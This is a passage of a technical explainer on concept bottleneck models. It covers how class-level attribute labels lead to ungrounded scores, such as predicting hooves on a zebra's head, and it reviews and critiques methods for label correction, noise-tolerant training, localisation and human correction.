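The program flips the label if $J$ is below a threshold $\theta$. Accuracy was best with $\theta$ near 0.7, which is surprisingly high because a label with $J = 0.65$ gets flipped even though most of the weighted evidence from its neighbours supports it.

Here is how this could work for the photograph of the zebra's head, with $p = 1$ and invented neighbours. The nearest is a tiger's head at distance 1, followed by a lion's head and another zebra's head, both at distance 2. The inverse distances are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the other zebra has the label "hooves", which gives $z = 0.25$. The photograph's own label is 1, so

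$$J = 0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.25$$

The program changes "hooves" to "no", which is right for this photograph. But the result depends on which species happen to be nearby, as it shows if a horse's head replaces the tiger's:

| Label on the zebra's head | Visible? | $J$ with the tiger nearest | $J$ with the horse nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| stripes: yes | yes | 0.75, kept | 0.25, flipped |
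| hooves: yes | no | 0.25, flipped | 0.75, kept |
| tail: yes | no | 1.00, kept | 1.00, kept |

When the horse is the nearest neighbour, the program keeps the hooves, which are not visible, and deletes the visible stripes. It keeps the tail in both cases because all these species have tails on their lists. The program removed the hooves because tigers and lions have paws. It could not detect whether the feet were visible, because the neighbours' labels are also class-level and contain no information about what is in the frame.

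Xu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Animals with Attributes has many photographs per species, so most of a photograph's neighbours may belong to its own species and carry identical labels. The method then finds fewer labels to change, and they say this is why it helped less here than on datasets with fewer photographs per class.

They tested the corrected labels on zero-shot learning, using two existing methods called SAE and MFMR. These are the shares of unfamiliar animals and birds that each method named correctly:

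| Dataset | SAE, class-level labels | SAE, corrected labels | MFMR, class-level labels | MFMR, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes | 53.0% | 56.4% | 64.9% | 69.5% |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 54.1% | 56.8% | 62.0% | 65.0% |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 33.3% | 38.0% | 51.5% | 56.6% |

The gains of about 3 to 5 points are consistent, but they don't show that the new labels describe the photographs more accurately, and nobody compared the corrected labels with human ones. Flipping labels that disagree with those of similar images makes the labels easier to predict from image features, and this alone could help a model on new animals.

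The only direct evidence is a display of ten attributes for four photographs each of humpback whales and antelopes. The class table lists the whale as black, not white, and not on the ground. For a tail photographed from below, the method changed the labels to white and not black, and for another picture it added "ground". Xu and colleagues consider both changes correct. The method also removed "big" from one of the whales, which is harder to defend. None of the ten attributes is a body part, so these examples don't show whether the method can detect that hooves or a tail are out of view.

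### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model can at least examine each photograph, and at far lower cost than a person. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared labels from three such models with the labels that came with three datasets. CLIP scores how well a phrase fits the image, Grounding DINO looks for an object or part that matches the phrase, and LLaVA answers a question about the picture. The table gives the average precision and recall:

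| Labelling model | Birds | Celebrity faces | Generated 3D scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53% / 58% | 58% / 65% | 32% / 30% |
| Grounding DINO | 97% / 90% | 56% / 54% | 18% / 64% |
| LLaVA | 92% / 66% | 69% / 67% | 13% / 13% |

The results for the 3D scenes are very poor, even though their attributes are simple colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that these pictures look too different from the models' training data.

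How good Grounding DINO's result on the birds is depends on the reference labels. If Debole and colleagues used class-level labels, as is usual with the 112 attributes, 97 per cent is suspiciously high. By the audit's rough figures, the crowdworkers who looked at the photographs would reach at most about 75 per cent precision and about 80 per cent recall against the species lists. A detector that matches the lists much better than people do is probably benefiting from information about the species, for instance because it was queried only for attributes on that species' list. If the reference labels are image-level, the same figures would be a real success.

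High agreement at this stage also doesn't guarantee grounded scores later. VLG-CBM learns from Grounding DINO's labels, but when Jeon and colleagues blacked out a body part in their masking test, it still predicted that part's attributes on average.

Debole and colleagues also trained CBMs on the three models' labels. On the birds, a label-free CBM that learned from CLIP's scores had a class F1 score of 0.68, close to the 0.69 of a CBM trained on the dataset's own labels, but its attribute score was only 0.25, compared with 0.91. VLG-CBM did better on attributes (0.79) and worse on species (0.60). On the faces, where the task was to predict "gender", every model had a class F1 score of at least 0.95, but none of those trained on vision-language labels scored above 0.51 on attributes.

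The attribute figures make more sense as areas under a precision-recall curve than as areas under the ROC curve, which is how Debole and colleagues describe them. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that an image with the attribute scores higher than one without it. Guessing would give 0.5, so 0.25 would mean that the model tends to rank the images backwards. With a precision-recall curve, guessing scores only the share of "yes" labels, so 0.25 would be close to guessing. Either way, the model could name the species well without predicting the attributes accurately.

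A simpler experiment in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* supports the same conclusion. ChatGPT labelled each species for the bird attributes without seeing photographs. The paper reports that these labels agreed with the dataset's only 21.8 per cent of the time. This figure may be the overlap between the "yes" labels, since answering "no" throughout would match at least 75 per cent of all entries. A CBM trained on ChatGPT's lists still named 68.5 per cent of the birds correctly, compared with 74.3 per cent for one trained on the dataset's lists, so attribute lists can be inaccurate and still identify species, as long as they are distinctive.

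The vision-language models in these comparisons are well behind current ones. Debole and colleagues expected larger models to label better but considered them too expensive for routine use. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, describes the same three labelling models and again warns that replacing manual labels can substantially lower the quality of the attributes. A newer model might recognise a rufous belly where CLIP fails. But it might also have learned more about birds, and so be more likely to assign attributes that the photograph doesn't show. A fair test would therefore score its labels for hidden parts separately.

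### Training that tolerates wrong labels

Instead of correcting the labels, researchers can try to make training less sensitive to errors. They usually test this by adding label errors on purpose. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, the researchers flipped each attribute label independently with a fixed probability. Flipping 10 per cent of the bird labels lowered class accuracy from 74.3 to 57.7 per cent. On Animals with Attributes 2, 30 per cent noise lowered it from 86.5 to 77.1 per cent.

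Their remedy during training is sharpness-aware minimisation. It looks for network weights $w$ at which the loss $\ell$ stays low even if the weights change slightly:

$$\min_w \max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ \ell(w+\varepsilon)$$

At each step, the algorithm moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. The idea is that a network that has memorised individual wrong labels tends to sit in a narrow dip of the loss, where a small change to the weights makes the network much worse.

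| Dataset | Labels flipped | Class accuracy, ordinary training | Class accuracy, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| birds | none | 74.3% | 79.0% |
| birds | 20% | 50.4% | 54.2% |
| birds | 40% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| animals | none | 86.5% | 87.8% |
| animals | 20% | 82.3% | 85.7% |
| animals | 40% | 41.9% | 46.5% |

On the birds, the method gained 4.7 points with no labels flipped and between 3.9 and 5.2 points with 10 to 30 per cent flipped. The similar gains suggest that it improves training in general more than it counteracts noise. At 20 per cent noise, it recovered about 4 of the 24 points lost. It changed attribute accuracy by less than one point at every noise level.

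The models in the table learned attributes and species independently. Joint training kept class accuracy much higher under heavy noise, but attribute accuracy suffered, which class accuracy alone would not show. With 40 per cent of the bird labels flipped, a jointly trained CBM still identified 50.1 per cent of the birds correctly, but its attribute accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent, well below what it would get by always answering "no".

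The researchers also had a simulated person correct the attributes the model was least certain about. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest for a score of 0.5 and zero for a score of 0 or 1. At 20 per cent noise, ten such corrections raised class accuracy on the birds from 50.3 to 82.0 per cent, compared with 62.1 per cent for ten corrections chosen at random. Adding sharpness-aware training to the uncertainty-based corrections raised accuracy to 85.1 per cent.

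This procedure would not catch the label error for the zebra's hidden hooves. In the earlier example of a possible zebra or horse, the best score under class-level labels was 0.97 for "stripes" and 1.00 for "hooves". These scores have entropies of about 0.19 bits and zero, so the procedure would ask a person to check the visible stripes first. The simulated person also copies the dataset's label, so if that label is class-level, the answer treated as correct for the hooves is "yes", even though they are hidden.

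Penaloza and colleagues changed the loss by adapting direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on pairs of answers in which people prefer one to the other. For each attribute, the CBM draws a "yes" or "no" at random according to its predicted probability. The loss treats the dataset's label as better than the drawn one, but does not assume that the dataset's label is correct. If the two differ, the CBM learns as it would from ordinary cross-entropy, and if they match, it learns nothing from the label on that draw.

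Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model gives to the dataset's label. Under cross-entropy, the label pushes the raw score towards itself with a strength of $1-\pi$. The model draws the opposite label with probability $1-\pi$, so under the preference loss the average push is $(1-\pi)^2$:

| Probability given to the dataset's label | Push under cross-entropy | Push under the preference loss |
|---|---|---|
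| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels distort the gradient less under their loss than under cross-entropy. The proof relies on the pushes being smaller, which is weak support for a claim of robustness. Halving cross-entropy would also shrink the distortion, but it would shrink the useful part of the gradient just as much. The table even suggests that their loss has a disadvantage, because a label that the model strongly contradicts, which may well be wrong, keeps 90 per cent of its push, while a label that the model already accepts keeps only 10 per cent.

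The experiments are better evidence. Without added noise, the new loss raised a CBM's class accuracy from 75.3 to 80.0 per cent on the birds and from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent on Animals with Attributes 2. The area under the ROC curve for attributes rose from 0.937 to 0.952 and from 0.959 to 0.971, respectively. On celebrity faces, class accuracy rose but the area under the curve for attributes fell slightly, from 0.873 to 0.857. Penaloza and colleagues also report that, when they flipped 10 to 40 per cent of the labels at random, performance fell less with the new loss than with cross-entropy.

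A more realistic test flipped bird labels at rates based on the original workers' certainty, from 10 per cent of the labels with the highest rating to 40 per cent of those with the lowest. The lowest rating means the part was not visible, so labels for hidden parts were flipped most often. The preference loss gave a class accuracy of 79.3 per cent and an attribute measure of 0.913, compared with 73.3 per cent and 0.876 for cross-entropy.

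### Random flips and errors shared by a whole class

Training can overcome random flips because the remaining correct labels outvote them. Class-level errors leave no correct labels to do this. Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of zebras' heads, all without visible hooves and similar enough that the network gives them the same score $s$. If people label them by eye and 20 per cent of the labels then flip at random, 80 photographs still say "no hooves". Cross-entropy is lowest at $s = 0.20$. Under the preference loss, the pushes balance when

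$$0.2\,(1-s)^2 = 0.8\,s^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\tfrac{1}{3}$$

With class-level labels, all 100 photographs say "hooves", and nothing pushes the score down:

| Labels on the 100 photographs | "Yes" | "No" | Best score, cross-entropy | Balance point, preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| labelled by eye, 20% flipped at random | 20 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| class-level | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

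Both losses reach the right answer when the label errors are random and the wrong one when the error is class-level. More photographs would make the average of the random errors more predictable, but would only repeat the class-level error. The preference loss moves the score toward 1.00 more slowly because its gradient shrinks as the score rises, but nothing stops the score at a lower value.

A noise-tolerant method could even make matters worse in a dataset that mixes class-table labels with corrected ones. Suppose 95 images of zebra heads carry the label "hooves" from the class table, and someone has correctly changed the label to "no" on five others. Those five look like random mistakes. The better a method is at ignoring rare disagreements, the more likely it is to ignore these corrections.

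The other kinds of noise in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* don't fill this gap. The researchers also flipped labels within groups such as wing colours, flipped neighbouring attributes together, and flipped attributes only on photographs whose species label they had changed. In each case they added errors to labels they took to be correct, but did not give every photograph of a species the same error. To reproduce the hooves problem, they would have had to start with image-level labels, copy the same unseen attributes to a whole class, and score the model against the original labels.

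How researchers score the attributes matters as much as how they corrupt the labels. Animals with Attributes 2 has only class-level labels, so the rise from 0.959 to 0.971 under the preference loss means the model reproduces the class table better. A model that correctly gave hidden hooves a low score would lose points.

Penaloza and colleagues show one example in which they covered the relevant part of a bird. A CBM trained with cross-entropy scored "white underparts" at 1.00 on the original photograph and 0.01 on the covered one. Their own model's score fell only from 0.71 to 0.53. They count this in favour of their loss, because a score near 0.5 indicates uncertainty about a hidden part. For a person reading the explanation, though, the cross-entropy model's score is more useful, because it no longer marks the white underparts as present, while the other model's score is still just above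 the usual cut-off.

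## Tying attribute scores to image regions and correcting them by hand

A model that tolerates wrong labels can still base every attribute score on the whole image. Several research groups have therefore changed the model so that a "hooves" score must come from a region that looks like hooves. But the model must also be able to give "hooves" a low score when no region shows them, as in the photograph of the zebra's head.

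### Attributes confirmed by a detector

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, use an object detector to decide which attributes each training photograph shows. They build their model in five steps:

1. A language model lists visual features for each class.
2. For each photograph, the detector Grounding DINO receives the list for that photograph's class. It draws a box around every feature it finds and gives each box a confidence.
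3. The researchers discard boxes below a confidence threshold. Features with a remaining box get the label "yes", and all others get "no".
4. A layer on top of an existing image network learns to predict these labels.
5. A linear layer learns to predict the class from the attribute scores, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero.

If the detector finds no hooves in the photograph of the zebra's head, the "hooves" label becomes "no", so the training data record what is out of view. In step 4, Srivastava and colleagues also crop some photographs to a single box and label the crop with only that box's attribute. This keeps crops that cut off the feet from being labeled "hooves". Cropping this way can also add errors, since a crop around a zebra's mane may show an ear that is now labeled absent.

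The detector can remove attributes from the class list but cannot add any, because it receives only that list. Let $D_j(x)$ be 1 if it would find attribute $j$ in image $x$ and 0 if not, whatever else is on the list. The best score under cross-entropy, which was a plain table lookup for class-level labels, is now

$$s_j = D_j(x)\sum_y M_{jy}\,P(y \mid x)$$

For the zebra's head, $D_j(x) = 0$ sets the "hooves" score to 0. When the detector fires, the score is the same lookup as before, so a tern with an unusual white belly still gets no "white belly" label if the list for terns gives the belly color as black.

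A network may not learn to predict $D_j(x)$ well from the picture. Suppose the detector confirms hooves in 60 per cent of zebra photographs. A network that recognises zebras but can't detect whether their feet are in view does best by scoring "hooves" at 0.6 for all of them, which still counts as a "yes". This could be one reason VLG-CBM kept predicting attributes after Jeon and colleagues blacked out the body part.

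Srivastava and colleagues judge the model mainly by class accuracy while limiting the number of attributes it uses. They measure this by the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of attributes with a non-zero weight per class. With five per class, VLG-CBM identified 75.8 per cent of the birds, compared with 53.5 per cent for a label-free CBM. On ImageNet the figures were 73.2 and 60.3 per cent.

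The limit on attributes per class is meant to expose meaningless attributes, since a model with enough random attribute directions can classify images well, but it didn't do this reliably on the bird images. A model with random directions and five attributes per species still reached 68.9 per cent accuracy, well above the label-free CBM, probably because the underlying network had already learned to separate bird species. With features from CLIP, the random model reached only 25.4 per cent, compared with 60.4 per cent for VLG-CBM.

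The limit does make short explanations more complete. Keeping only the five largest weights for each bird species changed 49.2 per cent of the label-free CBM's predictions but 0.12 per cent of VLG-CBM's. Five attributes therefore show a reader nearly everything that VLG-CBM's class layer used, although those attributes may still be ungrounded.

### One prototype per attribute

VLG-CBM's boxes affect its labels, but its network can still compute a score from anywhere in the photograph. Jeon and colleagues try to control the location as well. Their locality-aware CBM has no attribute labels for individual photographs and relies on CLIP for guidance:

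1. GPT-4o produces phrases that combine an attribute and a part, such as "striped black head", and matches them to species.
2. An image network divides the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid and computes a feature vector for each cell. The average of these vectors gives the attribute scores, and the scores give the species.
3. CLIP compares an image patch around each cell with every phrase and keeps the best seven for the birds.
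4. Each attribute has a prototype, a learned vector meant to resemble the features of cells that show it. The model learns the prototypes by predicting the species from a mixture of the seven selected for each cell, giving more weight to those most similar to the cell.
5. The three most similar prototypes in each cell indicate which attributes belong there. An extra loss pushes the network to draw each attribute's score from the cells that match its prototype.

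On the birds, this moved the evidence closer to the right parts. Jeon and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for attributes that GPT-4o judged present and kept the area above half the map's maximum:

| Measure | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | Locality-aware CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class accuracy | 73.2% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| Top attributes judged present by GPT-4o | 44.7% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| Highlighted area contains the part's marked point | 65.3% | 53.8% | 72.4% |
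| Share of the part's box highlighted | 37.6% | 30.6% | 51.2% |
| Overlap of highlighted area and box | 28.3% | 22.7% | 29.7% |

An ordinary network identified 78.3 per cent of the birds, so the loss in class accuracy was about three points. On photographs of cars it was about four.

Some of the improvement in location comes from highlighting more of the picture, since a larger area is more likely to contain the marked point even if it is placed no more accurately. The overlap in the last row barely rose, although the share of the box covered rose by more than a third. If we treat the averages as one typical case, the highlighted area grew from about 0.7 to 1.2 times the size of the box, and the share of that area inside the box fell from about 53 to 42 per cent.

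The GPT-4o figures also reflect lenient grading, because the prompt told GPT-4o to avoid being strict and to answer "present" when unsure. When Jeon and colleagues instead used the bird dataset's own attributes and human annotations, 62.8 per cent of their model's top attributes were present, compared with 55.2 per cent for VLG-CBM and 23.7 per cent for the label-free CBM.

The loss in step 5 can't teach the model that a part is out of view. Let $V_k$ be the list of contributions that the cells make to the score for attribute $k$, and $M_k$ the list of that attribute's prototype matches. The loss is

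$$\sum_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\operatorname{softmax}(V_k)\,\|\,\operatorname{softmax}(M_k)\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The softmax turns each list into positive shares that add up to 1, and the shares depend only on the differences between the entries. With two cells, contributions of 4 and 1 give shares of 0.95 and 0.05, and so do contributions of −1 and −4. But the contributions add up to the attribute's raw score, apart from a constant. The score is 5 in one case, which means "present", and −5 in the other, which means "absent", yet the loss is the same.

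The loss therefore controls where the evidence comes from, but not whether there is enough of it. The model can output a negative score, but its other two losses only reward correct species predictions. For the zebra's head, a high "hooves" score drawn from the muzzle would satisfy all three losses if CLIP matched "hooves" to the muzzle.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their model inherits CLIP's biases and that CLIP was not built to identify fine details. *DEAL* (Li, Ma and Peng, 2024) retrains CLIP itself so that its heatmaps for different attributes overlap less, while their average stays close to the heatmap for the class name. By the paper's own measures, this improved localisation by 10.9 per cent and class accuracy by 1.6 per cent on average. But the training captions list attributes that GPT-3.5 gave for the class, whether or not the image shows them. A photo of only a zebra's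 head would have "hooves" in its caption, and the method would encourage CLIP to find a separate place for them on the head.

### Maps trained along with the scores

*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a map for each attribute in calculating its prediction, instead of producing the maps afterwards. An image network supplies a grid of features and a summary of the whole picture. The model produces each attribute's map by applying that attribute's set of weights at every grid position. It also compares the summary with a vector for each attribute. A cross-attention module, in which one set of values determines how much weight another receives, combines the two results into attribute scores. A linear layer then predicts the class from these scores.

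Training rewards correct classes and attributes, and a further penalty encourages each grid position to respond to only a few attributes. None of these losses uses outlines of the attributes, so Zhang and colleagues could use the human outlines in RIVAL10 to test the maps. They compared SL-CBM with a post-hoc CBM and with CSS, an earlier CBM based on CLIP, all with the same type of image network:

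| Measure on RIVAL10 | Post-hoc CBM | CSS | SL-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class accuracy | 90.2% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Attribute accuracy | 40.0% | 85.7% | 90.2% |
| Overlap of map and outline | 4.7% | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| Share of highlighted area inside outline | 13.9% | 39.3% | 44.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that SL-CBM localises better than the other models, but CSS scores slightly higher on ordinary overlap. SL-CBM's highlighted areas contain less irrelevant material and probably miss more of the attribute. The maps for whole classes overlapped the objects' outlines by less than 0.2 per cent in every model, which is low enough to suggest a fault in the maps or the measurement.

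On the bird images, SL-CBM's class accuracy was 60.9 per cent, compared with 58.9 for the post-hoc CBM and 51.2 for CSS. Tying scores to maps therefore did not reduce accuracy relative to these two models, though an ordinary network might be more accurate than all three.

Even a correct map doesn't guarantee that the score came from the region it shows, because a summary of the whole image also enters the calculation. RIVAL10's labels do indicate when a tail is out of view. But the attribute loss compares scores only after a softmax, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the loss. The target is for present attributes to score 1 higher than absent ones, with no fixed score at which an attribute counts as absent.

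The accuracy measure doesn't test whether SL-CBM can identify attributes that are not visible. If people marked four attributes in a photograph, the measure takes the model's four highest scores and counts how many match. A model that ranked attributes perfectly would get full marks even if its scores didn't indicate whether the photograph shows four attributes or ten. SL-CBM would need a score cut-off that works across photographs to report an attribute as "not visible".

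### Matching image parts to examples

Alongside their localisation benchmark, Huang and colleagues proposed a remedy that also uses prototypes. It compares parts of a photograph with learned examples and adds losses that align features between layers of the network and between images. Saralajew and colleagues point out that such losses encourage a model to use local evidence but can't guarantee it, because a position deep in the network may not correspond to the same position in the photograph.

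Masking the rest of the photograph does provide a guarantee. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, cut each photograph into parts before predicting any attributes:

1. A segmentation network isolates a fixed number of parts and masks everything else.
2. The model compares each part with its prototypes and converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1.
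3. Every prototype has its own probability for each attribute. The part inherits the average of these, weighted by how well each prototype matches.
4. The model rounds the attribute probabilities to 0 or 1 and predicts the class from the result.

A person can view each prototype as a picture. The model re-encodes that picture and uses only the result, so a prototype can't carry information that its picture lacks. Halfway through training, the researchers replace each prototype with the most similar real image part from the training data. The finished model comes with a table of pictures and their attributes, which a person can check line by line.

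Suppose the isolated part is a zebra's head, and the model compares it with three prototypes. These numbers are invented:

| Prototype | Similarity | Match probability | "Hooves" in the table | "Hooves" after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zebra's head | 3 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0 |
| horse's legs | 1 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| lion's face | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted average for "hooves" is about 0.92, so the model predicts hooves. Masking guarantees that it used only the head, but training on class-level labels has led it to associate a zebra's head with hooves. A reader of the table can spot this mistake and change the prototype's entry to 0. The average then falls to 0.11, and the model stops predicting hooves for every photograph that closely matches this prototype. People can also delete prototypes or add new ones.

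This model can therefore indicate that an attribute is absent, provided that the labels or a person's edits mark it absent. Colamonaco and colleagues report class accuracy similar to that of other leading CBMs. However, they used no segmentation network for the bird dataset, and Saralajew and colleagues note that the model then treats the whole photograph as a single part. Nothing is masked, so the guarantee has no practical effect on the dataset where most of the problems described here have been measured. Smaller regions alone wouldn't be enough either, since the local-patch model trained on class-level labels used the bird's head to score its wings.

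### Correcting a score by hand

Relabelling a prototype makes the explanation true, but it also changes the class predictor's input. An intervention also changes this input, because a person replaces a predicted attribute score with a corrected value at test time. Koh and colleagues present interventions as a main advantage of CBMs. On the knee x-rays, replacing two attribute scores with the radiologists' values lowered the typical error in the arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

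For the birds, Koh and colleagues let a simulated person correct a whole group of attributes at once, such as all the wing colours. The sequential and joint models pass raw scores to the class layer, so "yes" and "no" have no obvious values. They used the 95th percentile of that attribute's raw scores in training for "yes" and the 5th for "no". If those percentiles were 5 and −6 and the attribute's weight for a class was 1.5, changing "yes" to "no" would lower that class's total by 16.5.

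Corrections raised class accuracy, but the gain was large only after several groups of attributes had been corrected. They helped the independent model more than the other two, perhaps because its class layer had learned from yes-or-no labels. Feeding probabilities to the class layer of a joint model made corrections work better, but raised the error without corrections from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

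Koh and colleagues used the visibility annotations to keep the test realistic, since a person can't correct the colour score for a leg that is out of the frame. According to their paper's main text, they replaced a score only if the attribute was visible, but according to another passage, they set hidden attributes to 0. For the zebra's head, skipping "hooves" leaves the false score in place, while setting it to 0 gives the class predictor a combination of scores that was absent from its training data. The published curves combine all the corrections, so they don't show what happened for hidden parts.

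In the earlier example, truthfully setting "hooves" to 0 lowered the total for "zebra" from 4.24 to 2.74. Adding an invented tiger shows how this can change the prediction:

| Class | Constant | Stripes weight | Hooves weight | Tail weight | Total with hooves at 1.00 | Total with hooves at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zebra | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 4.24 | 2.74 |
| tiger | 0.3 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.8 | 1.54 | 3.04 |

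The stripes score is 0.97 and the tail score is 1.00 both before and after the correction. Before it, the model names the zebra because of an attribute that isn't visible in the image. After it, every score the person has checked is correct, but the model names a tiger. Setting the hidden tail's score to 0 as well lowers both totals by 0.8, so the model still names a tiger.

Training on image-level labels would make this correction much less harmful. If hooves were visible in 60 per cent of zebra photographs and in no tiger photographs, the label "no hooves" would apply to 40 per cent of zebra photographs and all tiger photographs. Given that label, a well-calibrated class predictor would multiply the odds of zebra against tiger by 0.4, which the rest of the evidence could easily outweigh. With class-level labels, every zebra in training is labelled as having hooves, so nothing in the training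 data limits how strongly the predictor can count their absence against "zebra".

Corrections can also mislead when the part is visible. Saralajew and colleagues argue that if the model's "curved beak" score tracks the species, a class predictor trained on the model's scores learns to treat that score as evidence of the species. It then wrongly treats a person's judgement about the beak itself the same way. They did not test this directly.

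In their x-ray experiments, Koh and colleagues trained one joint model with very little weight on the attributes. Its attribute scores matched the radiologists' labels less well, and replacing those scores with the true values slightly increased the error.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to testing whether better localisation helps. They corrected up to 110 attributes on the bird data, choosing them at random or by measures such as the model's uncertainty. The corrections helped SL-CBM but made the post-hoc CBM and CSS worse. They attribute this to SL-CBM's more local scores, but SL-CBM also matched 83.7 per cent of the attribute labels, compared with 69.4 for the post-hoc CBM and 59.2 for CSS. A post-hoc CBM's scores also have an arbitrary scale, so replacing one with a 0 or 1 could disrupt the prediction even if the score was grounded. Isolating the effect of localisation would require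 models with similar attribute accuracy and scores on the same scale.

Correcting attribute scores with values copied from class-level labels can raise class accuracy because it gives the model the species' attribute list, one entry at a time. A test that uses these corrections doesn't measure what would happen if a person reported only what was visible.

### Typical of the species or seen in the image

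The conflict arises because one score has to represent both "this animal has hooves" and "hooves are visible here". An explanation could keep the class predictor's score and add a separate mark for whether the attribute is visible:

| Attribute | On the list for zebras? | Found in the photograph? | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| stripes | yes | yes | "stripes, seen in this image" |
| hooves | yes | no | "hooves, typical of zebras but not seen here" |
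| tail | yes | no | "tail, typical of zebras but not seen here" |

VLG-CBM already has most of what this would require. Its language model lists typical attributes for each class, and its detector looks for them in individual photographs. At test time, the detector could search for the attributes on the predicted species' list. The mark would have to come from the detector, because a mark based on the attribute score would repeat the score's mistakes.

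When a phrase was poorly supported, the phrase-critic chose a different sentence. Marking an attribute instead of dropping it keeps the explanation faithful, because the reader still learns that the "hooves" score contributed to the prediction. It also makes correcting the model safer, because the person checking the image can change the mark to "not seen" without setting the score to 0, which would change the prediction from zebra to tiger.

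Explanations also need a separate wording for attributes that the image contradicts. If the males of a species have red breasts and the image shows a brown female, "red breast, typical of the species but not seen here" would suggest that her breast was hidden. The explanation should say that the breast is visible and brown, which requires a detector that can search for colours not listed for the species.

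The marks would also help a reader catch the error described at the start of this subject, in which a model mistakes a tiger's striped flank for a zebra's. If the explanation lists "stripes, hooves, tail", the marks would show that only the stripes came from the photograph and that the model inferred the hooves and tail from its guess about the species. Without the marks, the list appears to give three independent reasons.
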